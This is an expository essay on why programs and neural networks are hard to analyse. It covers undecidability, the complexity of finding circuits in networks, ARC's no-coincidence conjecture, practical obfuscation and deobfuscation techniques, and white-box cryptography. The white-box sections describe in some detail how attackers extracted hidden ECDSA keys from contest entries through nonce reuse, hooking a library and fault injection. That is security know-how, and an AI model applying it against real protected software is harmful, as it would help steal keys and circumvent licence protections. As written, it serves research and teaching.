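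The theorem covers program equivalence, since "computes the same function as this mergesort" is such a property. No tool can therefore confirm in every case that a binary and its decompiled source behave the same way. Whether a program ever takes a certain branch depends on its inner workings as well as the function it computes, but the construction still applies if the branch comes right after the run of `p`. Disassembly is undecidable for the same reason. If the program runs `p` and then jumps into a block of bytes, those bytes are code only if `p` stops.

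### What the theorem leaves open

For many individual programs, it is easy to tell whether they stop. The function `f`, which counts the 1s in a number, erases one of them on each pass, so on a 32-bit number it stops after at most 32 passes. Programs with no loops, or only loops with a limit fixed in advance, always stop.

Rice's theorem also allows a tool to be right every time it gives a definite answer, provided it answers "unknown" for some programs. For example, a compiler that removes unreachable code deletes a branch only if it can prove that the program never takes it, and keeps every other branch.

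The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will loop forever. In principle an observer could wait for the program to halt or repeat a state, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

### Finite networks, too many cases

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size and finite precision. The network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so someone could in principle try them all. A 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ cases, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion cases per second, one computer would need 585 years and a million computers about five hours. But each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128 input bits in Olah's example give far too many cases to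 try.

Probably no method always avoids this growth. Two logic circuits differ exactly when some input gives them different outputs (*Characteristics of reversible circuits for error detection*, 2022). Anyone who has found such an input can prove the difference by running both circuits on it once. If the circuits are equivalent, no such input exists, and nobody knows a form of proof that is short in every case.

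NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete, which means that it is in coNP and that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in coNP and every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe no such method exists.

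Neural networks inherit this difficulty because logic circuits are special cases of them, as Waeldchen, Macdonald and colleagues point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. If a and b are each 0 or 1, one neuron can compute "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1), and another can compute "not a" as ReLU(1 − a). These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit.

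### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers who look for circuits inside neural networks face the same obstacle. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that is also part of most language models. They treated a circuit as a set of neurons and worked out how hard it is to answer the questions researchers ask about circuits.

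| What the researcher wants | For known inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: at most k neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: at most k neurons that change the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: at most k neurons whose values, copied from another run, bring that run's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
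| Necessary circuit: at most k neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: confirmation that removing up to k neurons from a given group changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Open |
| Gnostic neurons: neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another | Fast | Open |

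NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. Σ₂ᵖ probably lies above NP, and the search for sufficient circuits illustrates the difference. Someone who guesses a circuit for one known input can check the guess with a single run. If the circuit has to work for every input, checking the guess is an equivalence problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference between one input and all inputs partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a dataset and then fail elsewhere.

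Finding a circuit is still hard when the circuit is small and the network is shallow. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. If the number of steps grew exponentially only with the size of the circuit, say as 2²⁰ × 1,000, the search would take about a billion steps. Problems with methods of that kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding sufficient circuits is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable, even if the network's depth and the circuit's size both stay small. They reached similar conclusions for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits.

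Under standard assumptions, no fast method for these five problems can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. The proofs also rule out fast methods that are right in all but a few cases or with high probability, and methods that are always right and usually fast.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because only one of their neurons has to be essential. Suppose the 1,000 neurons stand in a row. The whole row reproduces the output, and an empty circuit does not. The researcher tests the first 500 neurons, then the first 250 if those worked or the first 750 if they didn't, and keeps halving the gap between a size that works and one that fails. After about ten tests, the researcher has a circuit that works but fails without its last neuron, though many of the others may be superfluous.

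Automated methods that remove components one at a time, as long as the output barely changes, also run in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. Checking robustness becomes manageable if the group of neurons is small, since 20 neurons have only about a million subsets to test on a known input.

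### Circuits with guarantees

Two groups have since proved limited guarantees for the circuits they find. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) want a circuit to agree with the full network on all of the infinitely many pictures within a small distance of some given ones. They feed the same picture to the network and to a copy of the circuit, and treat the pair as one larger network. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

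Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the circuit still passes the test without it. They ran it once with this proof as the test and once with a test that used only sample pictures.

| Pictures | Circuit size: sampled, proved | Time: sampled, proved | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.3 seconds, 10 minutes | 19.2% |
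| Everyday objects | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.2 seconds, 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.1 seconds, 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Runways | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 seconds, 3 minutes | 9.5% |

All the proved circuits hold over the whole region and are only slightly larger. But the guarantee covers only images close to the given ones, and the networks are small image classifiers. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

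Even "as small as possible" turns out to have several meanings. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that combines six parts with XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The pairs cancel, so the output is x₂. The whole network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. Removing any single part of the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} breaks it, but removing both v₂ and v₃ does not. Removing any part or combination of parts from {v₂, v₄} breaks it, but {v₁} also works and is smaller. A researcher who stopped at {v₂, v₄} would have a correct explanation that involves x₁ unnecessarily.

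In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address another weakness, which is that changing a few examples can change the circuit found. They delete examples at random, run any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in nearly all the results, and as outside the circuit if it appears in almost none. Otherwise, they abstain.

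The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose each run deletes each example with probability 0.9, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone replaces five examples, all five replacements are absent from a run with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and such a run is unaffected. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 41 percentage points, to 54%, which is still a majority. (The 95% is itself an estimate, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.)

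On image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components. But the certificate covers only how stable the circuit is when the examples change, so a method that always picked the same irrelevant neurons would also get a perfect certificate.

### From the worst case to real programs and networks

These hardness results apply to methods that must work for every network, including networks whose weights encode a logic puzzle. They don't show that any particular network is hard to analyse, and a method that fails on the puzzles might still succeed on every network that people train. The result about methods that err in only a few cases also allows this, because hard networks could be too numerous to count as "a few" in that theorem and still make up less than one in a billion.

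Programs called SAT solvers can often handle large logic problems, even though these are NP-complete in general, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them on the circuit questions that are NP-complete. Chip designers regularly use many different techniques to check whether two logic circuits are equivalent. These techniques don't always succeed, and Burgholzer and Wille write in *Exploiting Reversible Computing for Verification* (2023) that there is still no "silver bullet" for the exponential complexity.

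Programmers also write software to work and usually to be maintained, so most loops stop for a simple reason, as the one in `f` does. Much of that structure survives compilation. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because training rewards good answers, not weights that are easy to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits. Conflicting results are weak evidence that circuits are hard to find, though, because they would also occur if a network contained many equally good circuits, as the small XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues did.

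*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much a known structure can help. For systems described by logic circuits, checking whether one input can be dropped without changing any decision is coNP-complete. Simas studied a classifier that reads a handwritten digit as sixteen blocks with four possible values each. On 510 test pictures, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions. On all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible pictures, the classifier needed fifteen, so four necessary blocks had looked unnecessary in the tests.

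Simas could establish this without running the classifier on 4.3 billion pictures because the classifier is a decision tree. Each of the tree's end points covers a simple range of values for each block and gives a single answer, so Simas only had to compare these ranges with one another. A trained neural network does not come with such a description. The rarity of hard cases also does not help if someone has deliberately built one.

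### Whether there is always an explanation to find

All this assumes that there is something to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any seemingly outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, he would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this idea into a precise conjecture. ARC wants to explain why trained networks perform so much better than random ones, and believes such explanations exist because it accepts something like Gowers's principle.

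The conjecture concerns reversible logic circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Such a circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that form, and if the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none does is roughly

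(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have P anyway, such as one that flips every bit, but in that case the reason is obvious.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would. The advice serves as an explanation, pointing to whatever structure makes P plausible.

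If the figure were 100% for circuits without P, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers don't believe. Deciding P is coNP-hard. Any logic circuit C with n inputs and one output can be turned into a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that changes nothing if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros only if C(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when C never outputs 1.

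The 99% version is easier because the checker may accept some circuits that lack P, as long as they have a suspicious structure. Accepted advice is therefore evidence that a circuit has P, but not proof. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone could find the advice quickly.

One of the conjecture's proponents said in the forum discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. A critic there argued that most mathematical truths have no shorter explanation than the computation that confirms them. ARC's researchers replied that they expect explanations only for coincidences so unlikely that none should occur by chance. They had also sampled small circuits with property P and found an obvious reason for it in their structure, but this is limited evidence about large circuits.

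The conjecture still appears to be open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed in March 2025 that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC's researchers suspect that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. They have not worked on it directly for some time.

They now concentrate on what they call the matching sampling principle. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, propose that knowing a network's structure should allow an estimate of its average output at least as good as one from running it on random inputs. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An analyst who knows that the disaster requires all three, and that they are independent, can estimate each probability from about a million samples and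 multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Otherwise, the analyst would need about 10¹⁸ samples. For a network, an algorithm would compute the estimate from an explanation of the network's structure. Neyman and colleagues don't expect people to be able to read such explanations in general, because they might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

Winer (2026) reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* an algorithm that beats sampling on average for one kind of network with random weights, but acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it is looking for. ARC had hoped to avoid the need for one with a stronger, fully formal conjecture that some mechanistic estimate always does strictly better than sampling. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that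 an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a central version of that conjecture, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues are only slightly less confident in it, but they are less hopeful of finding a simple formal statement to use in its place.

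## Obfuscation in practice and how it is undone

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Most programmers have no reason to do this, but companies use it to protect licence checks and copyrighted films, and malware authors use it to slow down security analysts. Tools called obfuscators do it automatically, usually with several techniques at once.

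### Control-flow flattening

Flattening hides the order in which the parts of a function run. Applied to the earlier function `f`, which counts the 1s in a number, it might produce this:

```
unsigned f(unsigned a) {
    unsigned b = 0, state = 7;
    while (1) switch (state) {
        case 2: a = a & (a - 1); b = b + 1; state = 7; break;
        case 5: return b;
        case 7: state = a ? 2 : 5; break;
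    }
}
```

After each step, the program returns to the `switch`, called the dispatcher, which uses `state` to choose the next step. In the control-flow graph, every block now branches from the dispatcher, so a decompiler can't recognise the original loop by its shape. The code is still easy to follow with three blocks, but not with 200 blocks and state numbers like 1,516,223,301.

An analyst can undo this by tracing the program, which means running it and recording what it does. If `a` is 6, or 110 in binary, the states are 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 5. The repeated 7, 2 is the loop, and 5 is the exit. But if `a` is 0, the loop never appears in the trace.

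A tool can also work out the next state by tracing backward through the code. Block 2 always leads to 7, and block 7 leads to 2 or 5, so the tool can replace the jumps through the dispatcher with direct ones. D-810, an add-on for Hex-Rays, combines this tracing with simulated execution and known patterns, according to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026). The defender can make the tracing harder by computing each state from other values instead of storing it as a constant.

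### Branches with a fixed outcome

An opaque predicate is a test that always has the same result, though this is hard to see from the code. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so x(x+1) is always even. An obfuscator can therefore insert

`if (x*(x+1) % 2 == 0) real(); else fake();`

The program never calls `fake`, but an analyst who doesn't notice this will waste time reading it.

Tracing can't prove that a branch is fake. If a million runs all skip it, it might still be a backdoor that runs only on a particular four-byte value. Symbolic execution can tell a fake branch from a backdoor. The tool runs the code with an unknown x instead of a number and collects the conditions that x must meet to reach each point. A solver then checks whether any x meets the conditions for reaching `fake`. The last binary digit of x(x+1) depends only on the last binary digit of x, so there are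 two cases to check. The product is even in both, so no x reaches `fake` and the tool can safely delete the branch.

Symbolic execution becomes slow when a program has many branches that really can go either way. Thirty such branches give 2³⁰ paths, about a billion. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) names this path explosion as one of the method's main limits and adds that complicated arithmetic is also hard for solvers. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment by Banescu and colleagues in which a typical problem took a solver about 7.5 seconds before obfuscation. After flattening and translation into virtual-machine code, it took 438 seconds, which is about 58 times as long but still under eight minutes.

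### Mixed Boolean-arithmetic

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic hides a simple calculation in a longer one that combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. One common identity is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

XOR gives a 1 wherever exactly one of the two numbers has a 1, and AND gives a 1 wherever both do. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6, and 5 AND 3 is 001, or 1. The right-hand side of the identity is then 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which equals 5 + 3. The XOR is the sum without carrying, and the AND marks the places that produce a carry, which is worth twice as much as the place it came from. An obfuscator can apply the identity again to the addition that remains, and the result, written out in full, has ten operations instead of one.

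Algebraic simplification applies such identities in reverse. The Hex-Rays tool gooMBA does this and uses a solver to confirm that the shorter expression is equivalent. Four checks are enough to prove the identity above. XOR and AND treat each binary place separately, so the two sides agree for all numbers if they agree for single bits. The pairs 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1 give 0, 1, 1 and 2 on both sides, so there is no need to test all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers. This shortcut fails if the obfuscator also multiplies such terms together, because multiplication mixes the places.

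The obfuscator must also take care not to change what the program does. Feng and Saha illustrate a related technique by replacing `a + 1` with `(a * 4 + 4) / 4`. If `a` is 2³⁰ and the arithmetic wraps around at 32 bits, `a * 4` becomes 0 and the result is 1 instead of 2³⁰ + 1.

If no known identity fits, an analyst can use program synthesis, which works only from the expression's inputs and outputs. Suppose an expression gives 14 for the inputs 10 and 4, and 8 for 5 and 3. The tool tries short formulas until one fits both results. Because 10 and 4 share no 1s in binary, x + y, x XOR y and x OR y all give 14. On 5 and 3 they give 8, 6 and 7, so only x + y is left. The number of formulas to try depends on how complicated the hidden calculation is, not on how much the obfuscator has padded it.

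A formula that matches the samples may still be wrong, so a solver should check it. According to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, users of the tool QSynth have to find the obfuscated regions themselves, and another tool, Xyntia, can process only snippets of code. Synthesis finds nothing if the hidden calculation has no short formula, as with a good cipher.

### Code for a machine that doesn't exist

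Virtualization translates a function into instructions for an imaginary processor. The obfuscator makes up the instruction set and adds an interpreter, a program that carries the instructions out. Suppose the imaginary processor stores a single number and has five instructions:

| Byte | Effect |
|---|---|
| 23 | Set the number to the input x |
| 9 | Double the number |
| 14 | Add x |
| 60 | Add 1 |
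| 5 | Return the number |

The bytes 23, 9, 14, 60, 5 then compute 3x + 1. If x is 4, the number goes from 4 to 8, then 12, then 13. A disassembler shows only the interpreter, and the five bytes look like ordinary data even though they determine what the function does.

*Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code Through Automated Data Generation* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of such an interpreter. A virtual program counter tracks the current instruction. A dispatcher reads that instruction and jumps to the matching handler, the piece of machine code that performs the operation. To recover the instruction set, an analyst finds these parts, works out what each handler does and writes a disassembler for the new instructions. The analyst can then read the hidden function much like any other disassembled code.

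An and colleagues automated part of this by training a small language model on programs protected with the Tigress obfuscator. The model identified the roles of code blocks, such as dispatcher or handler, with up to 99.8% accuracy. The test programs were also protected with Tigress, so the model might do worse on other obfuscators. It also doesn't determine what a handler does, which can be most of the analyst's work if the obfuscator has rewritten the handlers with the other techniques.

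The four techniques impose different costs:

| Technique | Cost to the defender | Cost to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | An extra assignment and jump for each block | Runs that cover every path, or a tool that can compute each next state |
| Fixed branches | Extra tests, and space for code that never runs | A solver query for each suspicious branch |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Several operations in place of one | Very little if a known identity applies, otherwise a search |
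| Virtualization | Many machine instructions for each original one | Working out every handler, once for each instruction set |

Virtualization slows the defender's program every time it runs, which is a good reason to virtualize only the most sensitive functions. The analyst does the work of undoing it once and can share the resulting tool. However, an obfuscator can generate a new instruction set for each release with almost no effort, and the analyst then has to redo part of the work.

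### How well language models remove obfuscation

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* introduces BinDeobfBench, a benchmark built from 2,092 short competition programs. It applies six obfuscation techniques in all 63 combinations and compiles the results for four kinds of processor at four optimisation settings. This gives 2,108,736 programs, the total in the paper's introduction, although the paper later counts 1,564,816 binaries. The techniques include flattening, fixed branches and mixed Boolean-arithmetic, but not virtualization.

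The models received obfuscated code from a decompiler and had to clean it up. The table shows their average percentage scores for preserving the program's meaning.

| | One technique | All six |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDEOB, a small model trained for this task | 78.2 | 58.3 |
| ReCopilot, a small model trained on other binary analysis | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 69.7 | 62.9 |
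| Obfuscated code, left unchanged | 71.7 | Not reported |

DeepSeek-R1 started lowest of the three but lost the least as the obfuscation became heavier. The paper concludes that reasoning ability matters more than specialist training when a program combines many techniques.

These percentages measure how similar the model's version of each function is to the original, not the share of functions it got right, because the decompiled code can't be run. Slightly more than half of the score comes from comparing a small language model's numerical representations of the two functions. The rest depends on how many arguments, global variables, function calls and return values they share. A wrong constant in the middle of a calculation might hardly affect the score.

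This score is far from a test of behaviour. In the last row of the table, the obfuscated code scores only 71.7%, although it does exactly what the original does. DeepSeek-R1's attempts to clean it up score even lower. On mixed Boolean-arithmetic, gooMBA scored lowest, although it uses a solver to check its simplifications.

The benchmark is better evidence that models make code easier to read. By a formula that estimates reading effort, mixed Boolean-arithmetic made functions about 6.4 times as hard to read as the originals, and DeepSeek-R1 reduced this to 1.3 times, though a simplification can be easier to read and still be wrong. When flattening was the only technique used, the rule-based tool D-810 restored the original text much better than the best language model, with 83% similarity against 49%. But the rule-based tools couldn't process combinations of techniques, and they did poorly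 on obfuscated malware.

All the models in BinDeobfBench date from 2024 and 2025, and current agents, which can run a debugger or a solver, would probably do better. There is still little evidence about these agents beyond their failures on protected programs in Vals AI's tests. Radey and colleagues note that many studies of AI reverse engineering exclude obfuscated binaries. They also cite a finding that flattening and fake branches each cut the success rate of LLM4Decompile by over 70%.

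Feng and Saha fine-tuned three models on 680 obfuscated programs and found that the models preserved behaviour better when they also received data from KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. But Feng and Saha ran KLEE on the original programs, which an analyst wouldn't have. They also left out any program that caused a path explosion, so the result is little evidence about the programs analysts most need help with.

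### Keys hidden in running code

White-box cryptography is a harder test of obfuscation because the attacker wants one short secret. A streaming app has to decrypt films on the customer's phone, so it must contain the key in some form. The obfuscation is meant to keep the customer from extracting the key, even though the customer can read the whole program, stop it at any point and change its memory.

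A common method, which Chow and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, builds the key into lookup tables. Suppose one step of a cipher adds a secret digit k to a digit x and drops any carry, and the next step looks the result up in a public table S. The designer picks a random shuffle f of the ten digits and stores two tables:

T₁(x) = f(x + k)

T₂(y) = S(f⁻¹(y))

The shuffle cancels out, so the answer is correct, but neither k nor x + k ever appears in memory. An attacker can learn nothing about k from T₁ alone, because for any k some shuffle would give the same table. In this toy version, the attacker can still put all ten digits through both tables and compare the results with S. Real ciphers mix many values between steps, and a combined table would be far too large.

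Saxena and Wyseur (2008), in *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, note that the early designs came without security proofs and that other researchers had since broken them. An attacker can use one powerful attack without understanding the program. The attacker runs the program on many inputs, records the values it uses, and guesses a small part of the key. For each guess, the attacker calculates what an unprotected program would have in memory and looks for recorded values that vary in the same way. The basic version of AES, the cipher that protects most web traffic, has a sixteen-byte key. Guessing one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. The attack works if the shuffles leave a statistical trace of the values they hide.

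In the WhibOx contests, anyone can submit a program with a hidden key, and anyone else can try to extract the key. The organisers started the contests because companies wanted white-box cryptography, but secure designs were so hard to produce that some companies relied on home-made ones and kept their methods secret.

| Year | Task | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | All broken, the last after 28 days |
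| 2019 | AES encryption | Not given | Three unbroken at the close |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | All broken within 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | Not given | The two highest-scoring developers' best entries broken |

The 2017 count comes from *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019), and the 28-day figure comes from the WhibOx (2019) contest page. The rules allowed AES programs of up to 20 megabytes that took up to a second to run, so designers could make them far larger and slower than ordinary AES. The closing slides of WhibOx (2019) show three programs unbroken, but also that many entries arrived just before the deadline, which left attackers only about three weeks to break them. Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke the three winning programs in 2020.

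The 2024 survival times have to be inferred from the scores. An attacker who breaks an entry receives the points that entry has collected, and on the scoreboard of WhibOx (2024) the top two attackers have the same scores as the top two developers. The winning developer scored 224, up from 20 at WhibOx (2021). In earlier contests, points grew with the square of the survival time. If that was still the rule and the two winning programs were equally efficient, the 2024 winner lasted a little over three times as long as the 2021 winner.

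### Breaking a program without reading it

In the 2021 contest, the task was to sign messages using the elliptic curve P-256. In *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) explain how one team broke most of the entries. The team thought reverse-engineering each program would take far too long, so it looked for attacks it could automate.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a fresh secret number k for each message, derives r from k, and computes

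s = (e + rd) / k (mod n)

where e is a number derived from the message, d is the secret key and n is a public prime. If the signer uses the same k for two messages, r is also the same. Subtracting the two equations gives k = (e − e′) / (s − s′), and then d = (ks − e) / r.

Ordinary programs choose k at random, but a white-box attacker can switch off the source of randomness. The designers therefore had to compute k from the message, and many did it badly. The team asked each program to sign 32,896 chosen values and looked for a repeated r. This broke 60% of the entries without access to the code, because the key could be recovered from the signatures however well it was hidden in the program.

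Other attacks used the attacker's control over the program, but not an understanding of it. Many entries relied on a public library for arithmetic with large numbers. The team replaced the library with a version that logged every number it received, and the key or an equally revealing value turned up in 32% of the entries. The team also disturbed a run so that the program calculated a wrong value, r̃, and signed the same message with it. Since the program used the same k both times, the correct and faulty signatures give

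(r − r̃) / (s − s̃) = k/d (mod n)

and this ratio is enough to calculate d. The contest's winning team had submitted two strong programs. One of them fell to automated attacks, and the other only after someone had reverse-engineered it.

All of these breaks succeeded without an explanation of the whole program, because an attacker who wants a key needs only one weakness that the designer failed to prevent.

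### Higher costs without a proven minimum

Practical obfuscation clearly makes analysis more expensive, and that may be enough. A company that replaces its app every two weeks may only need each version to last that long. What the company doesn't have is a proof that no attack is much cheaper than the known ones. The 438 seconds in the experiment by Banescu and colleagues is the time one solver took, and a better method might take one second. Simple mixed Boolean-arithmetic looks formidable until someone notices that four checks are enough. The complexity results don't fill this gap, since they concern only the worst case. (Some theoretical constructions do come with a proof, but under assumptions about which problems are hard.)

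Yona, the reverse engineer whose advice Nanda recorded, is optimistic about such programs. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, he says of partly encrypted code and code added as a distraction that "the computer can understand it, so it should be understandable". Encrypted code, for example, must eventually be decrypted. He advises analysts to assume there is a shortcut and look for it.

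This advice has worked well in practice. A processor can't run encrypted instructions until something decrypts them, so an analyst can wait for that moment and copy them from memory. The interpreter for an imaginary processor has to specify what every instruction does. The attackers in the 2021 contest also looked for shortcuts and found one for every entry.

Running a program does not always expose its secrets to an analyst. A processor can execute the lookup tables of a white-box cipher without the key ever appearing in memory, so an analyst cannot simply copy it from there. A program can also leave part of its code encrypted on some machines. For example, it can try each incoming message as a password and use the right one to decrypt and run a hidden section. The analyst can see exactly where the decryption happens, but if the program stores only a hash of the password, the password is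 long and random, and the cipher is sound, neither the analyst nor the computer can decrypt the section until the right message arrives.

Even where the maxim holds, it gives no indication of how long understanding will take. Magin, a security researcher who works on automated reverse engineering, wrote in reply to Nanda's notes that much of modern practice is feasible only because of decades of work on tools such as IDA and Ghidra. An analyst who encounters a new virtual machine has no such tool for its instruction set and must first build one.

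## Obfuscation with a mathematical proof

Cryptographers want obfuscation to do more than make analysis harder. They define exactly what an obfuscated program must hide, then try to prove that no efficient attacker can recover it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved that, under the most natural definition, no tool can make every program unintelligible, although they remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs".

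### Virtual black boxes

Ideally, the code of an obfuscated program would be no more useful than a locked box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Virtual black-box obfuscation makes this precise. An obfuscator O turns a logic circuit C into a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient attacker A who reads O(C), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run C on inputs of its choice, such that

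|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

Here |C| is the size of the circuit, and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The attacker's output is a single bit, such as a guess at whether a stored key begins with a 1. If reading the code lets an attacker answer 1 with probability 0.9, someone who only runs the program must be able to answer 1 with nearly the same probability.

The definition is limited to attackers that output a single bit because allowing longer outputs would make it trivially impossible to satisfy. An attacker could output the obfuscated program itself, and someone with only black-box access usually can't write a program that does the same thing.

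Such an obfuscator would have many uses. The inventor of a fast method for factoring large numbers could sell a program that uses it to break codes, without revealing the method. A company could publish an obfuscated version of its encryption program, letting anyone encrypt messages that only the company could decrypt. Diffie and Hellman suggested this in the 1970s as a reason to think public-key encryption might be possible, before they had an example.

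### The impossibility proof

Choose two secret 128-bit strings, α and β, at random, and consider three programs:

```
C(x): if x == α: return β, else return 0
D(P): if P(α) == β: return 1, else return 0
Z(x): return 0
```

C hides a secret. D takes the code of another program, P, and tests whether P behaves like C on the input α. D stops P after a fixed number of steps, so the test always ends. Z always returns 0.

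Suppose someone can run C and D but can't see their code. C returns 0 unless they guess α. D returns 1 only if they submit a program that returns β on the input α, and each program they write has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of doing so. After a billion billion attempts, their chance of success is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, so they would see no difference if someone swapped C for Z.

Someone who has the obfuscated code of both programs can run D on the code of the first. If the first program is C, D runs its code on α, gets β and returns 1. If it is Z, D returns 0 (unless β is 0). Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because D only runs the code, and obfuscation must preserve what the code does. The code therefore makes it easy to learn one bit, whether the first program is C or Z, that is practically impossible to learn without it.

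This proves the result for a pair of programs. Barak and colleagues extend it to a single program by combining C and D into F, which takes an extra input that selects which of the two to run. An attacker makes two copies of F, sets one to act as C and the other as D, and runs the D copy on the C copy.

Logic circuits need one more step, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, too few to hold its own description. The circuit version of D supplies the bits of α in encrypted form. Given any logic gate and two encrypted bits, it also returns the gate's encrypted output. The attacker can then work through the circuit for C one gate at a time without knowing α. If the final result is an encryption of β, D reveals α.

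Barak and colleagues strengthened the theorem. They constructed a family of programs whose original source code anyone can quickly reconstruct from any equivalent program, although someone who can only run the program can't tell one particular bit of information about it from a coin toss. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time, or one allowed an occasional wrong output, would fail on these programs. If factoring is hard, such programs exist even among circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from units that count how many of their inputs are 1.

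The counterexamples are contrived, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular useful program. But they also constructed encryption schemes that are secure by the usual standards, yet anyone given a program that encrypts with the key can compute the key from it. White-box cryptography therefore can't rely on a method that hides the key of every secure cipher. A proof that an AES program hides its key has to use something specific about AES.

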